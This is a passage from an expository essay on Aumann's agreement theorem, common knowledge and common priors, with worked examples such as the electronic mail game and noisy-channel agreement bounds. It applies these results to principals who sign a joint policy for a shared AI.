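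To prove this, suppose that after the news arrives it is common knowledge that some trade is acceptable to everyone and strictly better for at least one trader. Before the news, the traders could have agreed to make this trade if that situation arose and to do nothing otherwise. By their own beliefs, this plan would have been at least as good for everyone as the original division, and better for someone. The original division was therefore not Pareto-optimal, which contradicts the starting assumption.

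Their example shows why it isn't enough for each trader to know that the other is willing. In a harvest version of it, Carol wins a dollar from Dan if the harvest is good, and Dan wins a dollar from her if it is poor. One of five signals has occurred, and Carol and Dan share the following prior.

| Signal | Probability of this signal and a good harvest | Probability of this signal and a poor harvest | Signals Carol cannot tell apart | Signals Dan cannot tell apart |
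|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 (true) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4, 5 |

Carol knows that the signal is 3 or 4, which gives her a 2/3 chance of winning. Dan knows that it is 2 or 3, which also gives him a 2/3 chance. Carol may then ask whether Dan would accept under each signal she considers possible. He would accept under both if he went by his own odds, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

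But Dan would refuse under signal 1, because he would know that the harvest had an 80% chance of being good. So if Carol knew only that the signal was 1 or 2, and Dan accepted, she could conclude that it was 2. She would then have a one in four chance of winning, so she should refuse whenever she knows only that the signal is 1 or 2. By the same reasoning, Dan should refuse whenever he knows only that it is 4 or 5. The bet can then go ahead only under signal 3, where each has an even chance of winning, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

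The no-trade theorem holds even if the traders have different priors about the harvest, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of news would be given a good harvest and given a poor one. It is therefore also relevant to Alice and Bob, who bet on the cake's colour because their priors differ. Once they have agreed on that bet, their policy is Pareto-optimal. If Bob later gets a private tip from the baker, it can't give them a reason to bet again, provided they agree on how reliable such tips are.

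### The dilemma for a shared AI

Critch's policy gains its advantage over fixed weights when the principals' beliefs differ, and it relies on those beliefs being common knowledge. If the principals have a common prior, their beliefs can't both differ and be common knowledge.

If the principals' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This applies to every event that the AI's policy depends on, so the principals have nothing to bet on, and Harsanyi's fixed weights do just as well as weights that change.

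If the parties' posteriors differ, those posteriors aren't common knowledge, and enough honest conversation would make the parties agree. An AI that acts on the beliefs they held when they signed may then carry out an outdated bet, as in the example of the robot and the cake.

A settled disagreement therefore requires different priors, and it would not surprise the parties. Cowen and Hanson explain that Bayesians always know each other's priors, so each knows exactly what the other would conclude from any given evidence and attributes the whole difference to their priors. Whether reasonable people can have different priors is a separate question.

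### The end of a conversation and its course

Many people reply that Aumann's theorem describes only where a conversation ends. A commenter on the community wiki page *Aumann's agreement theorem* objects to using the theorem as shorthand for the claim that if two people disagree, one must be irrational. The parties may both be ideal Bayesians, and each know that the other is, but still lack the common knowledge the theorem requires.

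Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis formalized this reply in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). They proved that almost any finite sequence of alternating opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. In one of their examples, both parties say 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4. So matching figures don't show that beliefs have settled, and neither do repeated ones. In another example, an expert keeps saying 3/4 while a student twice answers 1/4 and then agrees.

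The one exception is that if one party gives a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, because a rational person who is certain has in effect claimed a proof. The principals in the FrozenLake experiment would not meet this requirement, because only one was certain that every move would succeed. If both were rational and knew each other's beliefs, they must have had different priors.

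In *Rational Dialogs*, Polemarchakis concludes that evidence can refute the claim that two people have reached the end of such a process, but not the claim that they are approaching it rationally. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) similarly objects that the no-trade theorem assumes traders can already calculate the price at which the market will settle, and so doesn't explain how the market gets there.

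The reply answers the charge of dishonesty for individual disputes, but not for the general pattern. A single conversation in which John's estimate stays above Mary's throughout could be rational. But if onlookers can reliably predict such conversations, the parties are breaking Hanson's rule, which applies at every stage. Cowen and Hanson's case therefore depends on how predictable people are across many disputes, so no single transcript can establish it.

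Rational parties could in theory go through long stalemates, but these cases are also contrived, because parties who exchange exact figures almost always agree in one step. However, Hanson notes that a message that precise may have to carry an enormous amount of information, and that the parties may never converge if they keep receiving new private evidence between messages.

The principals of a shared AI have to sign a contract at some point, and they may sign too early. If Alice and Bob had stopped after their third statement, their contract would have recorded estimates of 1/3 and 1/2 as a settled disagreement, even though Bob's next reply would have removed it. To see that they were stopping too early, they would have had to ask whether the speaker could have said anything else, not just compare each statement with the one before. Just before Alice repeated her estimate of 1/3, an onlooker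 would have given her a one in four chance of announcing that she was certain, so Bob still had something to learn from her answer.

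## The case that beliefs between parties never fully settle

Alice and Bob needed four statements to settle their estimates of whether a number was 3 or 4. Critch doubts that people in real disputes ever get that far. In the 2020 interview with Filan, Critch called Aumann's conditions "robustly wrong" as a description of the real world. Critch thinks even careful people come nowhere near common knowledge of each other's beliefs, reaching about 0.3, not 0.99, on a scale where the theorem requires 1. Critch didn't define the scale, and nobody has measured this.

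### Disputes that change under discussion

Critch imagines two people arguing about whether people should have privacy from AI systems. After discussing what "privacy" and "should" mean, they reduce their dispute to whether people without this privacy will end up distressed. Both are pleased with their progress, but they haven't checked whether they mean the same thing by "distressed". One may count feeling slightly sweaty with a racing mind as distress, and the other may not. If so, they could agree about everything that will happen to people and still disagree about whether those people will be distressed.

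In Critch's experience, talking longer about a stubborn disagreement always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. This is hard to test, because Critch could tell anyone who reports a lasting disagreement to keep talking. Even if Critch is wrong, when Ben tells Ann "one third", his estimate becomes common knowledge only if it is common knowledge which event he is estimating. Two governments that each announce a 30% chance that a third country will "attack" may be giving the probabilities of different events.

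Beliefs can also change after the parties stop talking. In the partition model, a party knows everything that follows from its evidence, so thinking alone never changes its estimates. Suppose two governments share a thousand shipping records, which together show that a third country is moving fuel to its border. In the model, both governments know this as soon as they have the records. Real analysts might need months to see the pattern, and their estimate of the risk would jump when they did, even though they had received no new records.

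Filan suggested treating such a change as a change of prior, as when someone learns a new rule of inference. Critch replied that a person who does this is changing which Bayesian agent they are, and isn't behaving as a Bayesian agent at that moment. No physical agent could always behave as one, because that would take infinite computation.

Moral views can change in the same way. Critch's example is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people ask what rules they would want if they might turn out to be anyone. They can discover what is fair this way without learning any new facts about other people. The theory of jointly controlled AI leaves out such changes, which Critch considers a major shortcoming. Sharing evidence doesn't remove the problem, because principals who have told each other everything they know may not have finished thinking it through.

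### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists have a separate argument, based on unreliable messages, that common knowledge is hard to get. In their example, two divisions of an army occupy hills overlooking the enemy's valley. They will win if both attack at dawn, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp, where he may be caught. Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990) that under any plan that never sends one division into battle alone, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

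Aumann's test shows why. Each general knows whether he is attacking, and under such a plan he attacks exactly when the other does. The situations in which they attack therefore consist of whole cells of both generals' partitions. A zigzag that starts in one of these situations can't reach one in which they don't attack, so whenever they attack, the attack is common knowledge.

The messenger cannot give the generals common knowledge. Suppose five messages have arrived. The general who sent the fifth can't tell whether it arrived, so he can't rule out that only four did. If only four had, the general who sent the fourth couldn't have ruled out three, and so on down to none. This chain always leads back to the situation in which no message arrived and neither general had a plan to attack. *Common knowledge revisited* states the broader result that when messages may fail to arrive, they can't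 make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives a similar theorem for messages that may take any length of time. In that case, the generals can never have common knowledge that even one message has arrived.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks it absurd to conclude that the generals should stay in camp. In a doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman imagines them telling their king that they had exchanged only seventeen messages and didn't feel ready. They don't need common knowledge to attack. Suppose an angel visits each general separately and truthfully tells him that the other will attack. Neither knows what the other has heard, yet each has good reason to attack. If victory is worth M and attacking alone means a loss of L, a general should attack whenever he thinks the chance that the other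 will is above L/(L + M), which is one half when M and L are equal. The proof excludes such an attack because it covers only plans that can never go wrong.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game showing that a willingness to take risks isn't always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. Their payoffs depend on a state that only Lizzi can see.

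| Choices | State 1 (probability 0.51) | State 2 (probability 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 2 each |
| Only one chooses B | −4 for her, 0 for the other | −4 for her, 0 for the other |

In state 2, Lizzi's computer e-mails Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. The computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost, and each player then sees how many messages her own computer has sent. Suppose each message has a one in ten chance of being lost.

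If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, the state is 1. B never gives her a higher payoff than A in that state, so we assume she chooses A. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the state is 1 (probability 0.51) or the state is 2 and the first message was lost (probability 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). State 1 is then about 91% likely. Joanna's expected payoff is at least 1.8 from A and at most −3.5 from B, so she chooses A too.

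Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, with a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and the reply was lost, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So there is a 53% chance that Joanna received nothing and will choose A. B is therefore worth at most (−4 × 0.53) + (2 × 0.47), or about −1.2, while A is worth 0, so Lizzi chooses A. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she faces the same odds about whether Lizzi's has sent one or two, so she also chooses A.

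This step works for any number of messages, however rarely messages are lost. After a thousand messages, both players are certain that the state is 2, and each is certain that the other is certain, and so on through hundreds of levels. They still choose A and get nothing. If the state were common knowledge, each could choose B, expecting the other to do the same, and both would get a payoff of 2. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, as members of an alliance may.

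People who play the game do better than this. In experiments cited in Lederman's thesis, players often coordinate on B, though less often than people who can communicate openly. Lederman suggests that players think only a step or two ahead and expect the same of each other. The game is also unusual because a failed attempt at B loses more than a successful one gains, and because the computers keep sending confirmations until a message is lost. If they could send only one message and one reply, Joanna could choose B as soon as the message arrived. Her reply would have a 90% chance of reaching Lizzi, so her expected payoff from B would be (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 4) = 1.4. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* also shows that players can coordinate if a mediator informs both of them in the same way and messages fail rarely enough.

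These repairs would help principals sign a contract at a distance, since each needs only enough confidence that the other will sign. They do less to support the claim that a disagreement has settled, which requires that the principals have nothing left to learn from each other. People can coordinate while they still have much to learn from each other.

### What people have in plain view

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people lack common knowledge even of what they are both looking at. In his example, two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast and then another with a 300 cm mast. Each player wins $1,000 if both press a button and the second mast is taller, but a player who presses alone pays $100.

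The second mast is obviously taller. But the same object can look slightly different to different people, and Lederman assumes that people correctly judge which of two heights is greater only 80% of the time when the heights differ by 3%. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to him. Each step takes off another 3%, and after 37 steps the height is down to 97 cm. Roman and Columba therefore lack common knowledge that the mast looks taller than 100 cm, and one more step in the argument shows that they lack common knowledge that it is taller.

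The argument allows both players to know their own minds perfectly. It requires only that neither knows exactly how the mast looks to the other, and that they have common knowledge of how much appearances vary. In Lederman's example, the hosts publicly explain this variation. Anyone who denies that the players then have common knowledge of it must give up the usual view that public explanations create common knowledge. A defender of common knowledge could instead insist that Roman does know exactly how the mast looks to Columba, but that is a strong claim about access to another person's mind. Two governments counting tanks in the same satellite photograph have no better access to each other's impressions.

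The usual reply, following Lewis, is that a public event can create common knowledge without anyone having to work through the levels. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people treat public events this way. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally, and rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". When Edward and Sally had witnessed the event together, the average rating was 87.7% for a thought about the event itself and 72.5% for one with six levels of knowledge about knowledge. Participants then judged whether a sentence with eighteen levels, too many for anyone to follow, was justified. For the public stories, 63% accepted it. In a second study, which used cartoons and had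 57 participants, almost 90% did.

The participants also accepted such sentences without good reason. When one character had learned of the event without the other knowing, 23% still accepted the eighteen-level sentence. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the research, and the third spotted it.

The experiments show what people attribute to characters in a story, so Lederman could accept all the results and still deny that real witnesses have common knowledge. A public event makes public only what everyone can see. Principals who watch each other sign a contract see the signatures but not the beliefs behind them, and the participants' mistakes suggest that principals could easily think they had seen both.

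### Almost common knowledge

If parties cannot have exact common knowledge, an approximation might be enough. Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with probabilistic belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, state the agreement theorem that Monderer and Samet proved and Neeman later sharpened. If parties with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

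The proof resembles Aumann's. Let C be the set of states in which Alice's and Bob's posteriors are common p-belief. Let D be the union of Alice's cells in which she gives C a probability of at least p. Her posterior is the same in all of these cells, so it equals the probability of the event given D. At least a fraction p of D's probability lies inside C.

Suppose the event has probability c given C. Alice's posterior is lowest if the event never happens in the rest of D and highest if it always happens there, so it lies between pc and pc + (1 − p). Bob's cells give the same limits for his posterior, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

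For p = 0.99, the posteriors can differ by at most one percentage point, so if Alice is at 40%, Bob is between 39% and 41%. Aumann's result therefore still approximately holds when the parties are slightly short of common knowledge. For p = 0.3, the posteriors can differ by up to 70 points, so Bob could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Critch's 0.3 was not a value of p, but if real parties are that far from common knowledge, even a common prior would allow them to disagree about almost anything.

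Common p-belief also helps explain the electronic mail game. In state 2, a player should choose B only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. But each player always thinks her computer's last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than to have arrived, so state 2 never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages arrive. If the computers can send only one message and one reply, and both arrive, state 2 becomes common 0.9-belief. An exchange helps the players if it ends when both can be fairly sure it succeeded, which a longer chain of confirmations doesn't allow.

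Lederman thinks that retreating to common p-belief concedes too much. The arguments for it still depend on there being some facts of which everyone is certain, everyone is certain that everyone is certain, and so on. A version of the mast argument shows that Roman and Columba don't have this kind of certainty either. The calculation for the electronic mail game has the same weakness, since it assumes that Lizzi and Joanna have such certainty about the payoffs and the failure rate.

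Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure closeness to common knowledge with two numbers, δ and ε. They ask whether a fact is common knowledge on a certain kind of occasion, such as a summit at which each side hears the other's estimate. Each party must have a way to recognise the occasion, but may sometimes miss one or see one that isn't there. The total probability of these errors can be at most δ times the probability of the occasion. The fact can be false on at most a fraction ε of such occasions. If both conditions hold, the fact is (δ, ε)-common knowledge, which is ordinary common knowledge when both numbers are zero.

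If parties with a common prior have (δ, ε)-common knowledge of their posteriors, these differ by at most

(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

as long as 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1. If δ and ε are both 0.01, the posteriors are within 3 percentage points of each other. If both are 0.1, they are within about 27. Common p-belief converts into this measure with δ and ε both equal to (1 − p)/p. When p is below 5/6, these numbers are too large for the theorem to apply.

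The theorem also covers parties who know only a range for each other's estimates. Suppose two governments have exact common knowledge that one puts the chance of an attack between 60% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 40%. The ranges don't overlap, so the governments can't have a common prior.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider two parties who repeatedly tell each other their estimates through a noisy channel, which adds a random error to each figure. If the standard deviation of the errors is never more than s, the average squared gap between the parties' final estimates is at most 2s√V, where V is the variance of what they are estimating. For an event that both initially thought 50% likely, V is 0.25, so the bound is s and the typical gap can be as large as √s. That is 10 percentage points when s is one point (0.01), and about 22 when s is five points (0.05).

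The real gap may be much smaller, but even slight noise makes the guarantee loose. This kind of noise could represent a diplomat rounding a figure to "about two in three", but not Critch's misunderstanding about distress, because the theorem requires both parties to estimate the same quantity.

### What the bounds leave open

The bounds apply only to parties with a common prior. If two governments with a common prior put the chance of an attack at 70% and 30%, their estimates can't be common p-belief for any p above 0.6. But an observer who sees the 40-point gap can't tell whether the governments know little about each other's beliefs or started from different priors. If Alice and Bob have different priors, she could be 90% sure that the cake is red and he could be 90% sure that it is green, even when both estimates are common knowledge.

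So neither the bounds nor the impossibility arguments show whether principals with different priors know each other's beliefs well enough to sign a policy. Even if Alice can't have common knowledge of Bob's exact figure, she may have no reason to change her own if she is confident that his is between 85% and 95% and that he has no evidence she lacks. Whether that is good enough depends on how much error in the recorded beliefs a joint policy can tolerate. Critch raised the possibilities that she and Bob mean different colours by "red" or that one of them hasn't finished thinking, and these would worry her more than a gap at the 37th level of knowledge.

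Two governments could leave a meeting with the same kind of misunderstanding. Suppose their leaders agree aloud that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but put nothing in writing. Each government then has to guess how the other understood the agreement. Even a written agreement might not settle what "involved" means, since one government could think an officer must approve every strike while the other thinks it is enough that an officer could have stopped it.

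## Whether the parties must share a prior

Aumann's theorem, the results on conversations that end in agreement, and the bounds for almost common knowledge all assume that the parties started from the same prior. So whether Alice and Bob can knowingly keep disagreeing about the cake depends first on whether rational people must share a prior.

### The argument over common priors

Economists call the assumption of a common prior the Harsanyi doctrine, after Harsanyi, whose fixed weights require shared probabilities. He built it into his theory of games with incomplete information in 1967. Aumann defended it in 1987 and 1998, arguing that two rational people with the same information have no reason to believe different things.

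Morris (1995) asked why economists assume that people share prior probabilities when they let everyone have their own utilities. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility, both are personal and come from an individual's own choices. In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris also argued that people with common priors could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people often do. The economist Faruk Gul added that a prior makes little sense unless there was an actual time before the evidence arrived. Card players have such a time just before the deal, but a government doesn't, because it has always had some evidence.

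Critch, too, told Filan that common priors are "extremely unrealistic". On any reasonable account, people acquire their priors before they have met many others, and they differ in genes and culture. Even well-educated adults have rarely talked at length with peers from other cultures.

One reply is that we can assume a common prior without loss of generality. Expected utility depends only on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so both can change without changing any choice, as Hanson notes in a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and values a whole cake at 30. She would make the same choices if she thought red and green equally likely but valued a whole red cake at 54 and a whole green one at 6, because the products are 27 and 3 either way. If Bob's numbers are the reverse of Alice's, the two then have a common prior, and a robot that gives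 their utilities equal fixed weights would carry out their bet. If the cake is red, giving it all to Alice scores 54, while splitting it scores 40, from 36 for Alice's half and 4 for Bob's.

But this only relabels their disagreement. Alice doesn't care what colour the cake is. Hanson rejects this relabelling because thinking an event unlikely is different from caring less about what happens if it occurs.

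### Where a prior comes from

People often attribute different priors to different upbringings. Aaronson suggests going back to before the friends or kindergarten teachers who supposedly made the difference. If two people had the same prior then, their different experiences since have changed only their posteriors. Going back far enough leaves only genes to explain a difference in priors, and Aaronson asks how much confidence anyone should place in an opinion that different genes would have reversed.

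Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned this worry into a formal condition. In the usual models everyone is certain of everyone's prior, so nobody can ask how likely they were to get a different one. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which each party has a pre-prior, a set of probabilities for every combination of how the world is and who gets which prior. The parties' pre-priors may differ. The condition, called pre-rationality, is

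qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

where E is any event, pᵢ is party i's prior and qᵢ is its pre-prior. If a party took its pre-prior and then learned who had received which prior, it would have to arrive at the prior it had itself received.

Only the party's own prior appears on the right-hand side. Alice's pre-prior must therefore give a red cake a higher probability in situations where her prior would have favoured red. Once she has taken her own prior into account, she learns nothing more about the cake from Bob's.

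Suppose Alice and her brother Bob have different priors because she inherited a gene that makes people expect red and he inherited one that makes them expect green. Under the ordinary rules of inheritance, the reverse was equally likely. Pre-rationality requires Alice's pre-prior to give red a 90% chance given the genes they actually inherited, and a 10% chance if the genes had been switched. But their genes have no influence on a baker, so the two chances should be equal. Alice can't accept both pre-rationality and ordinary genetics unless her prior is the same as Bob's.

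Upbringing is no better a reason for parties to hold different priors. Children copy the adults around them, and Hanson sees little in standard accounts of culture to suggest that some children are better at picking out the adults' true beliefs. If one child did learn more from the adults, that would be a difference in information. Similarly, a government whose country has lived through two invasions may expect war more than its neighbour does, but the invasions are evidence it can share with the neighbour.

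Hanson's condition still allows different priors. A government could keep its own prior and meet the condition if it believed that God had revealed the future only to its founders. It would then disagree with its partner about where their priors came from as well as about the world, which is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title. Most people don't believe their own priors have a special origin like this, so Hanson concludes that their priors should usually be the same.

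Wei Dai, who reviewed the argument in two online posts, objected with the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether it will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Pre-rationality would require the robot to treat that flip as evidence about all other coins, which seems absurd. A later post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, argues that Hanson would want the robot to correct for the accident, just as people who learn that genes affect optimism should move towards the average for their species. The post agrees that something is wrong if the robot knows how it got its odds and keeps them anyway, but the robot breaks no law of probability, and Hanson's condition doesn't specify how it should change. Hanson replied that he aimed to add one constraint on rationality, and that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point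 is too much to ask at once.

The same post notes that two people who find that their beliefs differ only by genetic chance might reasonably average them, while averaging their values seems much less reasonable. This supports treating probabilities as less personal than tastes, though it doesn't explain why they would be. But Hanson's argument shifts the burden of proof, so if two governments attribute their disagreement to different priors, each needs a reason to trust its own prior.

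### Bets that both sides want

One can test for a common prior without assuming there was a time before the parties had any evidence. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observed that the priors a party could have started from are the weighted averages of the posteriors it might now have.

In the boiler example, Ann's posterior for the four batches is either (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). Every weighted average of these gives batches 1 and 2 the same probability, and likewise batches 3 and 4. Ben's posterior is either (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1), so every weighted average gives the first three batches the same probability. The only prior that fits both Ann and Ben assigns a probability of 1/4 to each batch. An onlooker could work this out without knowing anything about their initial beliefs.

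Now suppose that Ben, on hearing that the boiler isn't from batch 4, would think batch 1 twice as likely as batch 2 or batch 3. His posterior would be (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), and no prior would fit both him and Ann. They could then agree on this bet:

| Batch | Payment | Ann's expected gain, given what she would know | Ben's expected gain, given what he would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann pays Ben $4 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
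| 2 | Ben pays Ann $5 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 3 | Ben pays Ann $2 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 4 | Ann pays Ben $1 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Both parties expect to gain from the bet whatever the batch, so it is common knowledge that each expects to gain. Economists call such a bet agreeable. Morris, Samet and Yossi Feinberg proved that, when there are finitely many states, parties lack a common prior exactly when an agreeable bet exists.

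One half of the proof resembles the no-trade theorem. If the parties had a common prior, Ann's expected gain under it would be the average of her expected gains across her cells, so it would be positive. Ben's would be positive too. But whatever one wins the other loses, so their expected gains must add up to zero.

The other half is geometric. Each party's possible priors form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two such sets don't meet, a flat surface can separate them. The equation of that surface gives the payments. All of Ann's possible priors lie on the side where she expects to win, and all of Ben's lie on the other side.

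Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, extended the result to some infinite cases and stated it only in terms of what the parties now know and believe. This partly answers Gul, because a common prior need not describe any past moment. It can just mean that the parties' present beliefs allow no agreeable bet.

The result also implies that principals without a common prior always have an agreeable bet, but an AI can settle it only if it can observe the outcome, and the gain may be too small to matter. If Alice gave red a 51% chance and Bob gave it 49%, betting the cake would be worth 15.3 to each, so both would rather split it, which is worth 20 to each. *Almost Common Priors* gives an extreme example in which the parties' priors are so close to common that they may have to stake billions of dollars before both can expect to gain more than a few pennies.

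Exact common priors are rare. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proved that beliefs consistent with a common prior have measure zero among all the beliefs players could have about one another. The boiler example suggests why. Probabilities for four batches fill a three-dimensional space, in which Ann's possible priors form one line segment and Ben's form another. Two line segments in three dimensions usually don't meet, and almost any small change to Ben's figures would make these two miss each other.

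But asking the parties about their beliefs might never reveal that they lack a common prior. Lipman (2021) explains that if one asks what the parties believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on for any finite number of levels, a common prior implies little about the answers, only what would follow if the parties' priors gave positive probability to the same states. The difference shows up only in common knowledge, which involves infinitely many levels and which an agreeable bet also requires.

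### Knowing which prior it is

Sharing a prior doesn't by itself prevent people from knowingly disagreeing. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof also needs the parties to have common knowledge of which prior they share.

In Lederman's first example, Evens and Odds each estimate the chance that a hidden die shows an even number. Both start by treating all six numbers as equally likely. Evens then learns whether the number is in 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and Odds learns whether it is in 1–3 or 4–6. The die shows 1, so Evens now estimates the chance at 1/2 and Odds at 1/3.

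Normally these estimates couldn't be common knowledge, because Odds's estimate would have been 2/3 if the number had been 4, 5 or 6. But suppose that in those cases Odds would have had a different prior, which made 5 four times as likely as any other number. On learning that the number was 4, 5 or 6, Odds would then have given them probabilities of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and the estimate would again have been 1/3. Evens's estimate is 1/2 and Odds's is 1/3 whatever the die shows, so both are common knowledge. They differ even though the players actually share a prior and have both updated it correctly.

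Odds knows that they share a prior but can't be sure that Evens knows it. For all Odds knows, the die shows 3. If it does, Evens can't rule out 4, and so can't rule out that Odds started from the other prior.

Two people can knowingly disagree even when they have common knowledge that they share a prior. In another of Lederman's examples, they lack common knowledge of which prior they share, and they knowingly assign different probabilities, 2/3 and 1/2. This could happen if the rational prior depended on physical facts that nobody can know in advance.

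The parties also need common knowledge that they both update properly. Suppose the die again shows 1, and the question is whether it shows either 1 or 6. Arnheim learns whether the number is in 1–3 or 4–6, and estimates the probability at 1/3 either way. Diotima learns that it is in 1–2 and correctly says 1/2. If she had learned that it was in 3–6, she would have mistakenly said 1/2 instead of 1/4. Because she would say 1/2 in either case, her estimate is common knowledge, and so is their disagreement, even though she made no mistake this time.

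Lederman concedes that these examples feel artificial. In more natural examples, a party is unsure where in some range another party's prior lies. Two governments are surely in this position, since neither knows exactly what assumptions the other's analysts would have started from if things had looked different. So when scientists or jurors openly disagree after long discussion, as in Morris's argument from experience, this doesn't prove that their priors differ.

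Evens and Odds could still bet. Unlike Alice and Bob with their 40-cent ticket, they would learn nothing from each other's willingness to trade. By the betting test, they have no common prior, because the test covers what they would believe in every state, not just the true one. Principals who actually started from the same prior can therefore still make a bet that an AI has to settle.

### Agreement from conditional probabilities

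Parties can also be bound to agree without a common prior. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, replace each party's prior with a family of conditional probabilities, which specify what the party would believe if it learned one thing or another. They then prove a version of Aumann's theorem from these conditions:

- Certainty reflection: each party is certain of its own probabilities.
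- 1-closedness: if a party's information makes it certain of something more specific, that also counts as information it could have.
- Local consistency: take the smallest event that contains the true state and that both parties could have as information. Given that event, they have the same probabilities.

If the parties have common certainty of the probabilities they each give to an event, those probabilities are equal. Common certainty is defined like common knowledge, but with "is certain" in place of "knows".

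In one of their examples, the true state is a, b, c or d. Alice starts out certain that it is a or b, and Bob starts out certain that it is c or d, so they have no common prior. Then both learn that it is a or b. Bob had assigned this probability 0, but his conditional probabilities are still defined for it, and both his and Alice's make a and b equally likely. Both then assign probability 1/2 to a, and this is common certainty.

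Another of their examples shows the reverse. Suppose two governments share a prior and are certain that a third country will keep a treaty, but it attacks by air. The first government, which can't detect attacks by land, learns that the attack came by air or sea and becomes certain that it came by air. The second learns only that there was an attack and becomes certain that it came by sea. They now have common certainty that they disagree completely. Their shared prior gave an attack zero probability, so it didn't determine what to believe after one. The theorem excludes this case because the governments' certainties go beyond their information.

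Aumann's proof used the prior only within one cell of the meet, so agreement doesn't require the parties to share an entire prior. Parties with different priors can also make progress through conversation, and the computer scientist Aran Nayebi has derived bounds on the resources needed to reach agreement that allow for such differences. But two principals who have pooled all their evidence and still disagree fail even local consistency, because they assign different probabilities to the same situation.

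### Whether evidence removes the difference

Economists usually justify common priors by arguing that people may start out with different beliefs, but shared experience should bring them together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two parties agree on which events have zero probability, their forecasts of future observations will merge as the evidence accumulates. The principals in the FrozenLake experiment didn't meet this condition, because only one of them thought a failed move was impossible.

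Suppose two governments disagree about whether a third country has a secret weapons programme. The sceptical government puts the probability at 1/3 and the suspicious one at 2/3. Inspectors send both the same reports, and both know that each report has a 70% chance of being right. If seven of the first ten reports point to a programme and three point away from one, each government's odds are multiplied by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30. This takes the sceptical government to 94% and the suspicious one to 98%, and more reports would bring them closer.

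*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) considers parties who aren't quite sure how to read the evidence. Suppose the sceptical government is 99% sure that the reports are right between 69% and 71% of the time, while the suspicious one is 99% sure that they are right between 79% and 81% of the time. Each allows a 1% chance that the reports are uninformative, in which case any share of them might point to a programme. If 70% of the reports point to a programme, the governments' estimates change as follows.

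| Reports so far | Reports that point to a programme | Sceptical government's estimate | Suspicious government's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 14 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 400 | 280 | 99.9% | 68% |

After 20 reports the governments nearly agree, because 14 out of 20 is a plausible result whether the reports are 70% or 80% accurate. But if the reports were 80% accurate and there was a programme, about 320 of the 400 should have pointed to it, and a result as low as 280 would be extremely unlikely. The suspicious government concludes that the reports are uninformative and returns almost to its prior. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, in general, when the parties' doubts about the evidence are small enough, their beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. Two principals who signed a contract after 20 reports would have had good reason to think their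 beliefs were converging.

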